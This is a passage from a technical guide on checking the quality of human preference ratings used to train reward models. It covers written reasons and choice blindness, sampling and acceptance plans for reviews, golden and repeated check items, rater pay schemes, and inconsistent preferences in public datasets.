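NVIDIA analysed the reasons in both of its preference datasets. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons by topic. It classified 77.5 percent as discussing helpfulness, 61.4 percent correctness, 30.3 percent clarity and 23.6 percent length. Only 5.9 percent dealt with an answer's manner, such as how friendly or funny it was, and 1.4 percent with how closely it matched the user's opinions or writing style.

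Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their instruction to focus on substance worked, but it may have changed only what raters wrote and not how they chose. A rater who preferred an answer for its friendly tone could easily have justified the choice by calling the answer informative, perhaps without noticing that the tone had influenced them.

Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the written reasons in the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Words about correctness appeared in 62.4 percent of the reasons for science prompts but in 41.9 percent of the reasons for multilingual prompts, and the multilingual reasons were also much shorter than average. A reviewer worried that a rater rarely mentions facts should therefore compare that rater with others who work on the same kind of prompt.

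Words about length or detail appeared in 31.2 percent of the reasons, although NVIDIA's guideline gives length very little weight. Some of these reasons may still follow the guideline, because the keywords include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which often describe what an answer covers rather than its length. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole sentence before recording a defect.

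Keyword shares from the two papers are not comparable. Using the same word list, the newer paper reports correctness words in 67.7 percent of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons, while the original paper reports them in 12.9 percent. The fall described in the previous section comes from a single table, so this discrepancy does not by itself undermine it.

### Training a reward model on the reasons

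If the reasons explain the choices well, they might help a model learn to make the same choices. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt with two answers, write a reason in the style of the human raters and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 percent when they trained the same model to name the better answer without giving a reason.

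Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work out why one answer is better more effectively by itself than by imitating human explanations. But the results differed by subject. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, which they consider closest to their training data, the model trained on reasons scored slightly higher, at 82.2 percent against 80.0. It fell behind mainly in maths and code, at 84.9 against 90.9, and the dataset had excluded coding prompts. The reasons may therefore have contained something useful that did not transfer to other subjects. Wang and colleagues add that they had only about 6,600 comparisons with loosely written reasons, and that more structured reasons might give a different result.

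Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did not use raters' explanations when they trained similar models on HelpSteer3-Preference. These models write their own analysis before they score the answers. The researchers rewarded them for predicting the raters' preferences and helpfulness scores, and for using the right format.

### Reasons composed after the choice

A rater may pick an answer first and work out why afterwards. The reason can be sincere and specific, and describe the answers accurately, even if it didn't lead to the choice. If this happens often, a reviewer who checks the reason learns little about how the rater decided.

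People can be unaware of what influenced their choices. Wu describes an experiment, published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. Position may also affect preference ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second answer in 41.6 percent of comparisons and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether position caused this or whether stronger models had, by chance, written more of the second answers. If raters are as unaware of position as the people who compared stockings, their written reasons are unlikely to settle the question.

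In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness. They asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen faces, and asked people to explain their choices. By Wu's account, participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and a colleague reversed people's recorded views on moral questions, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes. People seem to notice more changes when they already hold a view, but a rater reading two unfamiliar chatbot answers usually doesn't have one.

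Wu applied the method to preference ratings. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. In four comparisons per person, Wu showed the answer the person had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. In one example, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about Lucifer's association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about being "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

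Wu used language models to sort the 200 reasons by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91 percent of swaps that nobody pointed out probably overstates how often swaps would go unreported in ordinary rating work. Wu's page showed only one answer, while professional rating tools often keep both on screen. Nine participants who never objected during the task also described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that noticing a swap makes no difference to the training data if the rater doesn't object. But it matters for the design of the form, because a button marked "this isn't the answer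 I chose" might prompt some of these raters to report the swap.

Many participants may also have had no strong preference to remember. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random choices. People can more easily miss a swap between two answers that seem about equally good. The large share of vague reasons also suggests that some participants weren't trying very hard.

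### What a reviewer can still learn from a reason

Wu's table allows a rough estimate of how many wrong ratings a reviewer could catch. Suppose the swapped answers had been recorded as the participants' choices. By comparing the reason with both answers, a reviewer might have noticed something wrong in the 18 cases where participants objected and the 69 where they described the other answer, or 43.5 percent of the total. Sending vague reasons back to the rater would have stopped another 35.5 percent, although the rater might then have written a better defence of the wrong answer. The remaining 21 percent would probably have passed, because the reasons were specific and fitted the swapped answer. Requiring reasons to mention something particular to the answers is therefore useful even if raters compose the reasons after choosing.

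The reviewer can also test the claims in a reason without knowing what caused the choice. The recipe rater wrote that both amounts of stock were right, but the amount in Answer A was wrong. This error is a defect in the reason whether the rater chose A for its brevity or because it came first. Feedback should address the claim, as in "Answer A has the wrong amount of stock", which gives the rater something to correct. It should not speculate about motives, as in "you were taken in by the tidy list".

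A reason can also show that the rater was right and the reviewer wrong. Kutlu and colleagues point out that a worker who disagrees with an expert can use a written reason to defend their answer or expose a mistake in the expert's. In a trial run by McDonnell and colleagues, the workers and one of the researchers agreed with each other but not with the official judgements. The official judgements came without reasons, and the researchers eventually gave up on the dataset because they couldn't explain those judgements.

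Wu recommends methods that make people state their criteria before they choose. The form could show the prompt first and ask what a good answer must contain, then reveal the two answers. Raters might still ignore their criteria, but the reviewer could compare each choice with what the rater wrote beforehand. For the recipe prompt, a rater who had noted "450 g rice, 3 onions, 750 ml stock, list only" would have had the right amount of stock written down while reading answer A.

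## Choosing which ratings to review, and how many

A careful review can take longer than the rating did, so developers can rarely review every rating in a large batch and instead review a sample. From a random sample, they can estimate roughly what share of the ratings in the batch are defective, meaning that they fail the pass rule. Developers can also target ratings that are more likely to be defective, such as those from new raters. They find more ratings to fix this way, but the share of defective ratings is probably higher in a targeted sample than in the whole batch.

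### Drawing a random sample

The developer closes the batch, lists every rating in it and has a computer pick, say, 200, giving each rating the same chance. Reviewers must then check all 200. If they swap a long technical comparison for an easier one, the sample is no longer random and the estimated defect rate will probably be too low.

Suppose 12 of the 200 ratings are defective. The estimate for the batch is 6 percent, but a different 200 would probably have given a different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this. If the developer drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula for one good version, the Wilson interval:

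(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the defective share of the sample, n is the number of ratings reviewed, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the result is 6.83 percent plus or minus 3.36 points, or about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. If the contract with the supplier allows up to 5 percent defective ratings, this sample isn't enough to determine whether the batch meets that limit.

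Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which would give 2.7 to 9.3 percent. It works badly when defects are rare. If the reviewers find none, it gives an interval from zero to zero, even though the unreviewed ratings may contain defects. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly discourage it and recommend an exact interval, which is usually a little wider than Wilson's. Neither interval accounts for reviewers' mistakes, which need a separate correction.

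Klie and colleagues found that the number of items that need review changes only slightly once a batch has more than 1,000 items. Reviewing a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule, because 5 percent is 50 ratings in a batch of 1,000 but 5,000 in a batch of 100,000.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported using people to label or check the data. Only 18 percent of the papers with human labelling gave an error rate. Where researchers had inspected part of the data, the median sample was 200 items. Most had picked a round number or a percentage, and no paper gave a statistical reason for the choice. One person rated quality management across the survey and judged it subpar in about 30 percent of the papers. That person could count only what the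 papers reported, so some teams may have checked more than they wrote down.

The survey advises inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. If the true error rate is 5 percent, 456 items are enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points.

### Looking where defects are likely

For a targeted sample, the developer first writes rules for which ratings to review. The rules might cover ratings from a rater's first week, comparisons of two long answers made in under 20 seconds, and comparisons on medical prompts. Software lists the ratings that match each rule, and reviewers take a random selection from each list.

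Software can also flag suspicious ratings directly, such as those where an existing reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Some of these will be legitimate minority preferences. This check will also miss errors that the model shares with the raters. If raters favour long answers and the model scores them higher too, the software won't flag ratings where length decided the choice. Klie and colleagues consider automatic detection less suitable for estimating quality because the sample it produces may be biased.

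The error rate among labels chosen for review because they look suspect can be far from the overall rate. TACRED is a dataset of about 106,000 sentences, each labelled with the relation between two things it mentions, such as a person and an employer. Its creators checked 300 random sentences and found 6.7 percent of the labels wrong. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, rechecked about 5,000 sentences where at least half of 49 models disagreed with the label. They changed about half of those labels, but only 8 to 9 percent in a comparison group of easy sentences. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had the whole dataset relabelled and concluded that 23.9 percent of the original labels were wrong.

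Sample size can't explain much of the gap between the two error estimates for TACRED, although the survey by Klie and colleagues uses the dataset to argue for larger samples. The original checkers found 20 wrong labels in 300, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 4.4 to 10.1 percent, well below the 23.9 percent reported by Stoica and colleagues. They had redefined several labels and changed the labelling task, so their standard was partly different. If the original checkers had inspected 3,000 sentences by their own standard, they would probably still have found an error rate close to 7 percent.

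### Estimating the rate from a targeted sample

A developer can still estimate the overall rate from a targeted sample by weighting each group by its share of the batch. If new raters made 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings in a batch, and reviewers check 100 of theirs and 100 of everyone else's, the new raters' rate gets a weight of 10% and the rate for everyone else gets 90%.

| Group | Ratings in batch | Reviewed | Defective | Defect rate |
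|---|---|---|---|---|
| New raters | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 100 | 4 | 4% |

New raters made only a tenth of the ratings in the batch, so the correct estimate of the batch's defect rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6 percent. Adding up the results without this weighting gives 24 defective ratings in 200, or 12 percent, which is too high. A random sample of 200 from the same batch would have contained about 11 defective ratings, fewer than half as many.

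The weighted estimate is a little less precise, because each reviewed rating in the larger group stands for 90 ratings. In this example it is about as precise as a random sample of 162. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, extends the Wilson interval to samples like this one. Using 162 instead of 200 in the formula gives an interval of 3.0 to 10.3 percent.

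Reweighting works only if reviewers pick at random within each group and leave no group out. Each rating also has to belong to exactly one group, so a new rater's very fast rating can't be in both a new-rater group and a fast-rating group. The TACRED recheck left out sentences that between 11 and 24 of the 49 models got wrong, which were in neither the hard group nor the easy one, so no weighting of Alt and colleagues' results could produce a rate for the whole dataset.

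### What a batch sample says about one rater

If 100 raters made the 10,000 ratings, a random sample of 200 contains an average of two ratings per rater. The sample may be large enough to judge the batch, but two ratings are too few to assess any one rater.

Reviewing 20 ratings per rater gives only a rough estimate of that rater's defect rate. If none of the 20 is defective, the upper bound on the true rate is still about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a rater with a 13.9 percent defect rate has a 5 percent chance of showing no defects in 20 ratings (0.861^20 ≈ 0.05). The estimate is even less certain when some ratings are defective. In a NIST example with four defective items in 20, the 90 percent interval runs from 7.1 to 40 percent.

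Small samples also make it easy to blame the wrong raters. Suppose all 100 raters have the same true defect rate of 6 percent, and reviewers check 20 ratings from each. On average, about three raters will have four or more defective ratings in their sample by chance. A manager who dismissed the three with the most defects would be dismissing people who are no worse than the rest.

Reviewers would need to check 59 ratings from each person, or 5,900 for the whole group, to lower the upper bound for a clean record to 5 percent. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that expert inspection can be an inefficient way to assess individual preference raters. Hidden test questions can add evidence without more reviews, but each rater needs to answer enough of them. A poor result in a small sample justifies reviewing more of that person's work but not dismissing them.

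### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A developer who only needs to decide whether to use a batch of ratings can use acceptance sampling. The developer sets a sample size and a maximum number of defective ratings in advance, then rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than that maximum.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that reviews 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. For a large batch, the chance of acceptance depends on the true defect rate:

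| True defect rate | Chance of accepting the batch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 6% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

Suppose the developer is happy with 3 percent and can't tolerate 12 percent. The plan will wrongly reject 7 percent of batches at the good level, called the producer's risk because the supplier bears it. It will also wrongly accept 11.5 percent of batches at the bad level, called the consumer's risk. Whether the plan accepts a batch at 6 percent is largely a matter of chance.

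To find a plan for other rates and risks, software starts by allowing no defects and searches for a sample size that keeps both risks within their limits. If no size works, it allows one defect, then two, and so on. The required sample grows quickly as the two rates get closer. When Klie and colleagues tried to separate batches with 1 percent errors from batches with 3 percent, their fixed plans needed 585 reviews for one dataset and 682 for another.

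NIST also calculates what happens if inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. For batches of 10,000, the average number of items inspected per batch rises from 753 at a 3 percent defect rate to 8,854 at 12 percent. The most defects remain when the initial defect rate is moderate. Batches that arrive with 6 percent defects still have an average of 3.7 percent after inspection, compared with 1.4 percent for batches that arrive with 12 percent, because inspectors usually reject the worse batches and then check every item.

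Few review teams could check 10,000 ratings, so looking for the cause of the errors is more practical. If one rater has been reading the scale backwards, redoing that person's ratings may correct most of the errors. The developer should then draw a new sample, since the first 52 ratings are the ones most likely to have been corrected. Repeatedly sampling an unchanged batch until one sample passes makes a bad batch more likely to be accepted. With three attempts, a batch with a 12 percent error rate has about a 31 percent chance of passing.

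### Stopping early

Under the 52-rating plan, a reviewer who finds four defective ratings can stop, because the batch will be rejected whatever the remaining ratings show. If 12 percent of a batch's ratings are defective, stopping early cuts the average number of reviews from 52 to about 32. It saves hardly any reviews on good batches, because the reviewer has to read nearly all 52 ratings to be sure of acceptance.

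A sequential test can also let the reviewer accept a batch early. After each rating, the reviewer updates a figure, which starts at 1, for how much better the results so far fit a bad batch than a good one. If 12 percent of ratings are defective in a bad batch and 3 percent in a good one, each defective rating multiplies the figure by 12/3, or 4, and each clean rating multiplies it by 0.88/0.97, or about 0.91. For the same two risks as before, the reviewer rejects the batch when the figure passes about 12.6 and accepts it when the figure falls below about 0.12. The reviewer can accept if the first 22 ratings are all clean, or reject if two of the first four are defective.

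A test that can stop early works only if reviewers take the ratings in random order. If they start with Monday's ratings and stop early, they learn only about Monday's. They also shouldn't report the share of defective ratings at the stopping point as the batch's defect rate, because that share tends to be too high when the test stops after a run of defects.

Klie and colleagues simulated such tests on two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, where people had marked names in text, 6.4 percent of sentences contained an error. With an acceptable error rate of 1 percent and an unacceptable rate of 3 percent, stopping early reduced the average number of reviews from 585 to 92. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 2 percent of labels were wrong. Because that is between the two rates, stopping early saved far fewer reviews,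 reducing the average from 682 to 462. A borderline batch can keep a sequential test going for a long time, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping when the number of reviews reaches the fixed plan's sample size and then applying that plan's limit.

Across the researchers' calculations, the best sequential plans needed about half as many reviews as estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. However, the developer learns only whether the ratings pass, and can't tell whether the error rate rose from 2 to 4 percent over a month. The researchers also had not yet tried the method in a live labelling project.

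### Splitting a fixed review budget

The split below is an illustration for a developer who can pay for 1,000 reviews a week and receives four batches of 10,000 ratings from 100 raters.

| Purpose | Reviews | How to choose the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each batch | 4 × 150 = 600 | At random from the whole batch |
| Check ten raters | 10 × 20 = 200 | At random from the work of new raters and those with earlier defects |
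| Find critical defects | 200 | From ratings where software finds that the choice, scores and reason don't fit together |

If nine of the 150 random ratings in a batch are defective, the interval for that batch's defect rate is wide, at 3.2 to 11.0 percent. If all four batches give the same result, the weekly interval narrows to 4.4 to 8.2 percent, which is more useful for tracking quality over time. Only the 600 random reviews should count towards these figures.

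Critical defects get their own share because random samples are bad at finding rare errors. If none of the 600 random ratings has a critical defect, the true rate could still be 0.5 percent, or about 200 of the week's 40,000 ratings. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for judging a margin of error relative to the rate. A one-point margin is small for a defect rate of 20 percent but useless for a rate of 0.5 percent.

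The acceptance limit can also be stricter for critical defects. CQE Academy (2019), a training site for quality engineers, advises setting the tolerated defect level according to how critical the item is. The developer might reject any batch with a critical defect among its 150 random ratings. This rule would reject 95 percent of batches in which 2 percent of ratings have critical defects, but also 14 percent of batches in which only 0.1 percent do. Since one critical defect is weak evidence against a batch of 10,000 ratings, it may be better to review another 150 before rejecting the batch.

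The split should change as the project does. In their survey, Klie and colleagues suggest inspecting a smaller share of ratings once the process has settled down, which would leave more reviews for checking individual raters. A new guideline or supplier would be a reason to move those reviews back to random samples. With only 300 reviews a week, the developer could run the 52-rating plan on all four batches, which takes at most 208 reviews, and use the rest for possible critical defects, but this would leave reviewers almost no time to check individual raters.

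## Hidden checks: known answers and repeated questions

A developer can check individual raters by hiding test comparisons in each rater's ordinary work. Software can score these tests, so they take little of the reviewers' time. A test can be a known-answer item, also called a golden question or honeypot, whose answer the developer has settled in advance, or a repeated item, which the same rater sees twice.

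In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five professional raters judge pairs of videos for a reward model. They made 5 percent of the pairs honeypots, which have known answers, mixed them in at random and discarded all the data from anyone who failed. They don't say how many misses counted as failing. The threshold matters because even a rater who gets 99 percent of honeypots right has only a 37 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right.

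### Choosing the items

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for a known-answer item. The answer must be certain, because if careful people split evenly over a comparison, the developer can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. The item must also have the same format as the rest of the work and come from the same kind of material. Otherwise, raters can recognise the tests, answer them carefully and rush the rest.

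A developer can use an existing reward model to find candidates. The model estimates the chance p that a person would prefer answer A, and its certainty is 2 × |p − 1/2|. In the first section's example, a gap of 0.8 between two scores gave a probability of 0.69, so the certainty is only 0.38. A gap of 9.2 gives a probability of 0.9999 and a certainty of almost 1. The developer ranks the comparisons by certainty and takes those at the top.

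Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this on six preference datasets, one of which held GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. In most of the datasets, for the tenth of comparisons where the reward model was most confident, its predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90 percent of the time.

That is good enough for a shortlist but not for an answer key. If 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect rater will score about 95 percent, and the developer may blame the rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the candidates. The experts should look especially for comparisons where the model may have preferred an answer only because it was longer. If several good raters later miss the same item, the key's answer is probably wrong, or the guideline has changed since that answer was written.

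### A test with 90 raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of hidden check on Prolific. They gave 90 people seven ordinary comparisons and two checks each, and asked which answer was safer. Half the participants saw two known-answer comparisons that the reward model had picked. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which answer to select. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to catch people who aren't reading.

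Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention check that "looks similar to the others". The researchers then compared people who got both checks right with those who missed at least one.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven comparisons: both checks right | At least one check wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real known-answer items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
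| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real known-answer items are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about four percentage points, or about 0.3 of the seven comparisons each person made. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference is about five points even if each half of the participants split evenly between passing and failing, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

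The experiment also can't show whether the checks or the bonus made people work harder, because nobody did the task without them.

### Why easy items measure attention

All seven ordinary comparisons in the experiment had fairly clear answers, so the known-answer items predicted how people would do on other easy questions. In real rating work, many comparisons are close or need some checking. A rater who reads both answers but never does the arithmetic would pass an item where one answer is dangerous and the other harmless, but would miss the 700 ml of stock in the recipe example.

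A known-answer item can have a definite correct choice that isn't obvious. Suppose both answers to the recipe prompt are bare lists, identical except that one has 750 ml of stock and the other has 700. A rater who multiplies 500 by 1.5 will know that the first is correct, but one who skims will have to guess. Items like this test whether the rater did the work the guideline requires.

Planting an error in a correct answer is also a cheap way to make test questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 method by Oleson and others called programmatic gold, which alters existing labelled data to produce new test questions. People audit the data to decide which alterations to make.

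Known answers don't suit some parts of the job, such as comparing poems, because no planted error can test whether a rater has good taste. Treating the majority's favourite as the correct answer would penalise careful raters with unusual preferences, so the developer should leave these comparisons out of the answer key.

### How known-answer items wear out

Known-answer items lose their value when raters recognise them. In the previous section's example project, 100 raters made 40,000 ratings a week, or 400 each. If 5 percent of these are known-answer items, each rater sees 20 a week. A pool of 50 items would last two and a half weeks before raters saw repeats, while a pool of 1,000 would last almost a year.

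Raters can also identify test items by discussing what they have seen. With a pool of 50 test items, about 40 people see each one every week, whereas only a few see an ordinary comparison, so any comparison that two colleagues both remember is probably a test. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite 2018 work by Checco, Bates and Demartini on how workers can collude to defeat such checks, and warn that using too few items makes this easier.

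The developer can watch for this by adding new items every week and comparing scores on old and new ones. If a rater gets 98 percent of the old items right but only 85 percent of equally difficult new ones, the old items are probably no longer a reliable check.

A larger pool also allows more checks per rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. The table shows why. It uses their assumption that a rater either judges carefully or flips a coin, and it also assumes that careful raters always get the items right.

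| Items | Pass mark | Chance that a rater who is careful 80% of the time passes | Chance that a rater who is careful 95% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 6% | 4% |

At 20 items a week, the developer needs five weeks to reach the second row.

### What a repeated item measures

Repeated questions don't need an answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) proposes self-consistency monitoring, which shows each rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two choices match. Because this compares raters only with themselves, it doesn't penalise them for unusual preferences.

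The meaning of the score depends on how people behave when they see a comparison again. A rater might judge carefully with probability η = 0.8 and otherwise guess. If 90 percent of people would choose answer A in a comparison, and the developer treats A as the known answer, the rater's expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

For the repeated question, we first assume that a rater may be careful on one viewing and guess on the other, and that a careful rater always makes the same choice. The rater is careful both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the choices then match. In the remaining 36 percent of cases, at least one choice is a guess, so they match half the time. The overall probability of a match is therefore 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, which equals the score on the known answer only by coincidence.

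Now suppose that even careful people don't have a fixed preference, and each careful judgement independently has a 90 percent chance of favouring A. The rater then chooses A with probability 0.82 each time, and the two choices match with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70.

Liu, Wang and colleagues instead assume that a rater is either careful on both viewings or guesses on both. If careful raters always repeat their choices, the two choices match with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The table gives all four combinations.

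| | Careful raters always repeat their choice | Each careful judgement is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on both viewings or on neither | 90% | 76% |
| Careful or not separately on each viewing | 82% | 70% |

All four figures are for the same rater, who is careful 80 percent of the time. A developer who observed 70 percent agreement but assumed the conditions behind the 90 percent figure would conclude that the rater was careful only 41 percent of the time.

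The first row fits raters who skim every long comparison, and the second fits raters whose attention depends on the time of day. The delay between viewings also affects the score. After ten minutes, a rater may remember the first choice and repeat it, which makes the score too high, but after a month they may have changed their mind for good reasons.

### Repeats compared with expert checks

Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for some instability with a number δ. A careful rater contradicts the earlier choice with probability δ/2, which makes the chance of a match

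1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

An expert check has a similar formula. If the rater and an expert judge the same comparison independently, the chance that they agree is

1/2 + ηc/2, where c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

Here p is the chance that a careful rater chooses A and q is the chance that the expert does. The larger the number that multiplies η, the more we learn from each check about the rater's care. So repeats are more informative when 1 − δ is larger than the average value of c.

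On close comparisons, c is small. If p and q are both 0.69, c is 0.14. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 57 percent of the time, and one who is careful four times out of five agrees 56 percent of the time. An expert would need to judge thousands of comparisons to tell the two raters apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that expert checking needs roughly 100 to 500 samples per rater on three of the four datasets they studied. It needs far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most preferences were clear. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each answer. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, the expert could have to redo a large part of that rater's work.

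Repeated questions can require far fewer comparisons than expert checks if δ is small. Suppose the developer wants to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80 percent of the time, with the chances of the two possible mistakes totalling about 10 percent. On comparisons that split people 90 to 10, checking agreement with a typical expert takes about 440 comparisons. With δ at 0.02, the value Liu, Wang and colleagues use in one of their simulations, about 50 repeats are enough.

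However, that value means careful raters contradict themselves on only one repeat in a hundred. If each careful judgement is instead an independent random draw, 1 − δ equals 4 × (p − 1/2)². This is also the value of c for an expert whose preferences match the population's, so repeats lose all their advantage. The case for repeats therefore depends on whether people's preferences are stable. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a careful rater's preferences should be stable.

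Repeated questions also miss systematic errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or who has misunderstood the guideline, will choose the same answer both times. Swapping the order of the two answers on the second viewing at least exposes a rater who always clicks the one on the left.

### Paying raters by their scores

Developers can reward good scores with an all-or-nothing bonus for reaching a pass mark, as in the Prolific experiment, or with pay in proportion to the score.

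Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the bonus with proportional pay in a mathematical model where raters weigh pay against effort. They calculate how much worse off the company is than if it could observe each rater's effort directly. As the number of checks n grows, this loss shrinks in line with 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. They prove that no payment scheme can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore reduce the loss to roughly 44 percent of its original size with the bonus, and to 25 percent with proportional pay.

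The bonus does worse because raters adjust to the pass mark. Raters who are almost certain to pass gain little from further effort, so they ease off until they have a real chance of failing. Those who dislike risk then need higher pay to accept that chance. If raters don't mind risk, proportional pay works perfectly in the model, however few checks there are.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not from a trial of both schemes with real raters. The model also assumes that the company knows enough about raters' attitudes to effort and money to predict how they will respond. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive the same rate for bonuses based on a wider range of checks. They add, in the bonus's favour, that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters make.

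Either scheme would be risky if it used only repeated items, since raters could earn full pay by always choosing the longer answer. Adding known-answer items in which the shorter answer is better would reduce the pay of raters who did this.

### Inconsistent scores in two public datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether raters have stable preferences. They examined two datasets in which people gave scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Because people gave scores rather than choosing directly between two answers, the results may not fully apply to preference ratings.

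The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
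| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Both headline rates call for caution. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, the rater may have had good reason to score two different answers differently. PRISM's average difference of 23.7 points is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the column. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce that figure.

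The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, covering 392 of the 673 observations, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher harm score, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. The other three pairs are a better test because the prompts in each pair meant the same thing in different words. In those pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2 percent of observations and by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

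On the four pairs where a difference was expected, people rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9 percent of cases. This is stronger evidence of a problem than a large gap in the expected direction.

### Why the same answer got different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause.

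| Classification | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no real preference | 25 (56.8%) | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot, and a different aspect stood out each time | 14 (31.8%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person seems to have misread the answer or the task | 4 (9.1%) | A reply that just repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
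| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cared about the issue but hadn't settled on a view | 1 (2.3%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The shares also depend on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this result largely follows from their definition of a non-attitude, which depends on whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

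Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they also appear among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when recruiting.

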